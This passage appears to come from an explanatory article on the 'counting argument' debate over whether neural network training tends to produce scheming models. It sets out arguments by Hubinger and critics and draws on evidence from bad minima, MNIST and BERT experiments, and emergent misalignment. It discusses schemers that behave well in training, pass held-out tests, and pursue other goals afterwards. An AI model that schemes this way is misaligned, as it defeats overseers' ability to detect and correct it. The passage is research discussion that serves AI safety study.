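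In the discussion of the essay, defenders of counting replied that one should count settings of the weights, not functions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued that simple functions correspond to more settings because they leave more of the weights free. For example, among programs 30 bits long, about a million compute a function that needs only 10 of the bits, because the other 20 can take any value, while only 1,024 compute a function that needs 20. Counting settings predicts that networks generalize, so the comparison with overfitting doesn't refute it.

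Another reply argues that this corrected count still favors schemers, because "pursue some goal" has a shorter description than "be helpful", and a schemer with any goal would give the right answers in training. It also acknowledges that deception requires extra computation, which would make schemers less likely if training favors fast computations as well as short descriptions.

A critic in the discussion objected that once simplicity determines the weighting, the number of possible goals does not matter by itself. The critic cited a game-playing system that trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, and learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to correct this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. The dispute has continued. A May 2026 post, *counting arguments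 in ai safety*, defines a counting argument as one that expects the more numerous outcome unless there is a strong reason to expect the other.

### What bad minima add to the dispute

Bad minima support one premise of the counting argument, which Belrose and Pope accept, by proving that networks can perform perfectly in training and behave very differently afterwards. They also support the objection that a large number of bad solutions doesn't make them likely. With 600 MNIST training images, a function drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit would get about 10% of new digits right. In the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues, the typical weight setting that fits the training data gets 75.0% right, and gradient descent averages 88.5%. Counting weight settings therefore gives a much better prediction than counting functions, but the training procedure still changes the result.

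The training procedure can also lead to a network that generalizes poorly, as plain SGD did when it started from weights trained on random labels. So a procedure that works well from ordinary starting weights may not work well after every training history. This matters for large language models, which go through several stages of training with different aims.

Another weakness of the comparison with overfitting is that developers can detect overfitting on held-out examples and change their methods until it goes away, whereas a schemer would pass such a test by definition. The 100 BERT models all generalized to new examples from MNLI, but one couldn't tell from this which of them could distinguish a subject from an object. Evidence that networks rarely overfit is therefore only indirect evidence that they rarely scheme. The variation among the BERT models did have limits, though, and their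 errors followed a shortcut that one could have predicted from the training data.

Emergent misalignment suggests that measuring the properties of solutions is more useful than counting them. The broad solution seems to be common because it takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable than the narrow one, and researchers can measure both properties. A similar experiment on scheming could give copies of one model different long-term goals, train all the copies further in the same way, and test which goals survive on inputs unlike those used in training.
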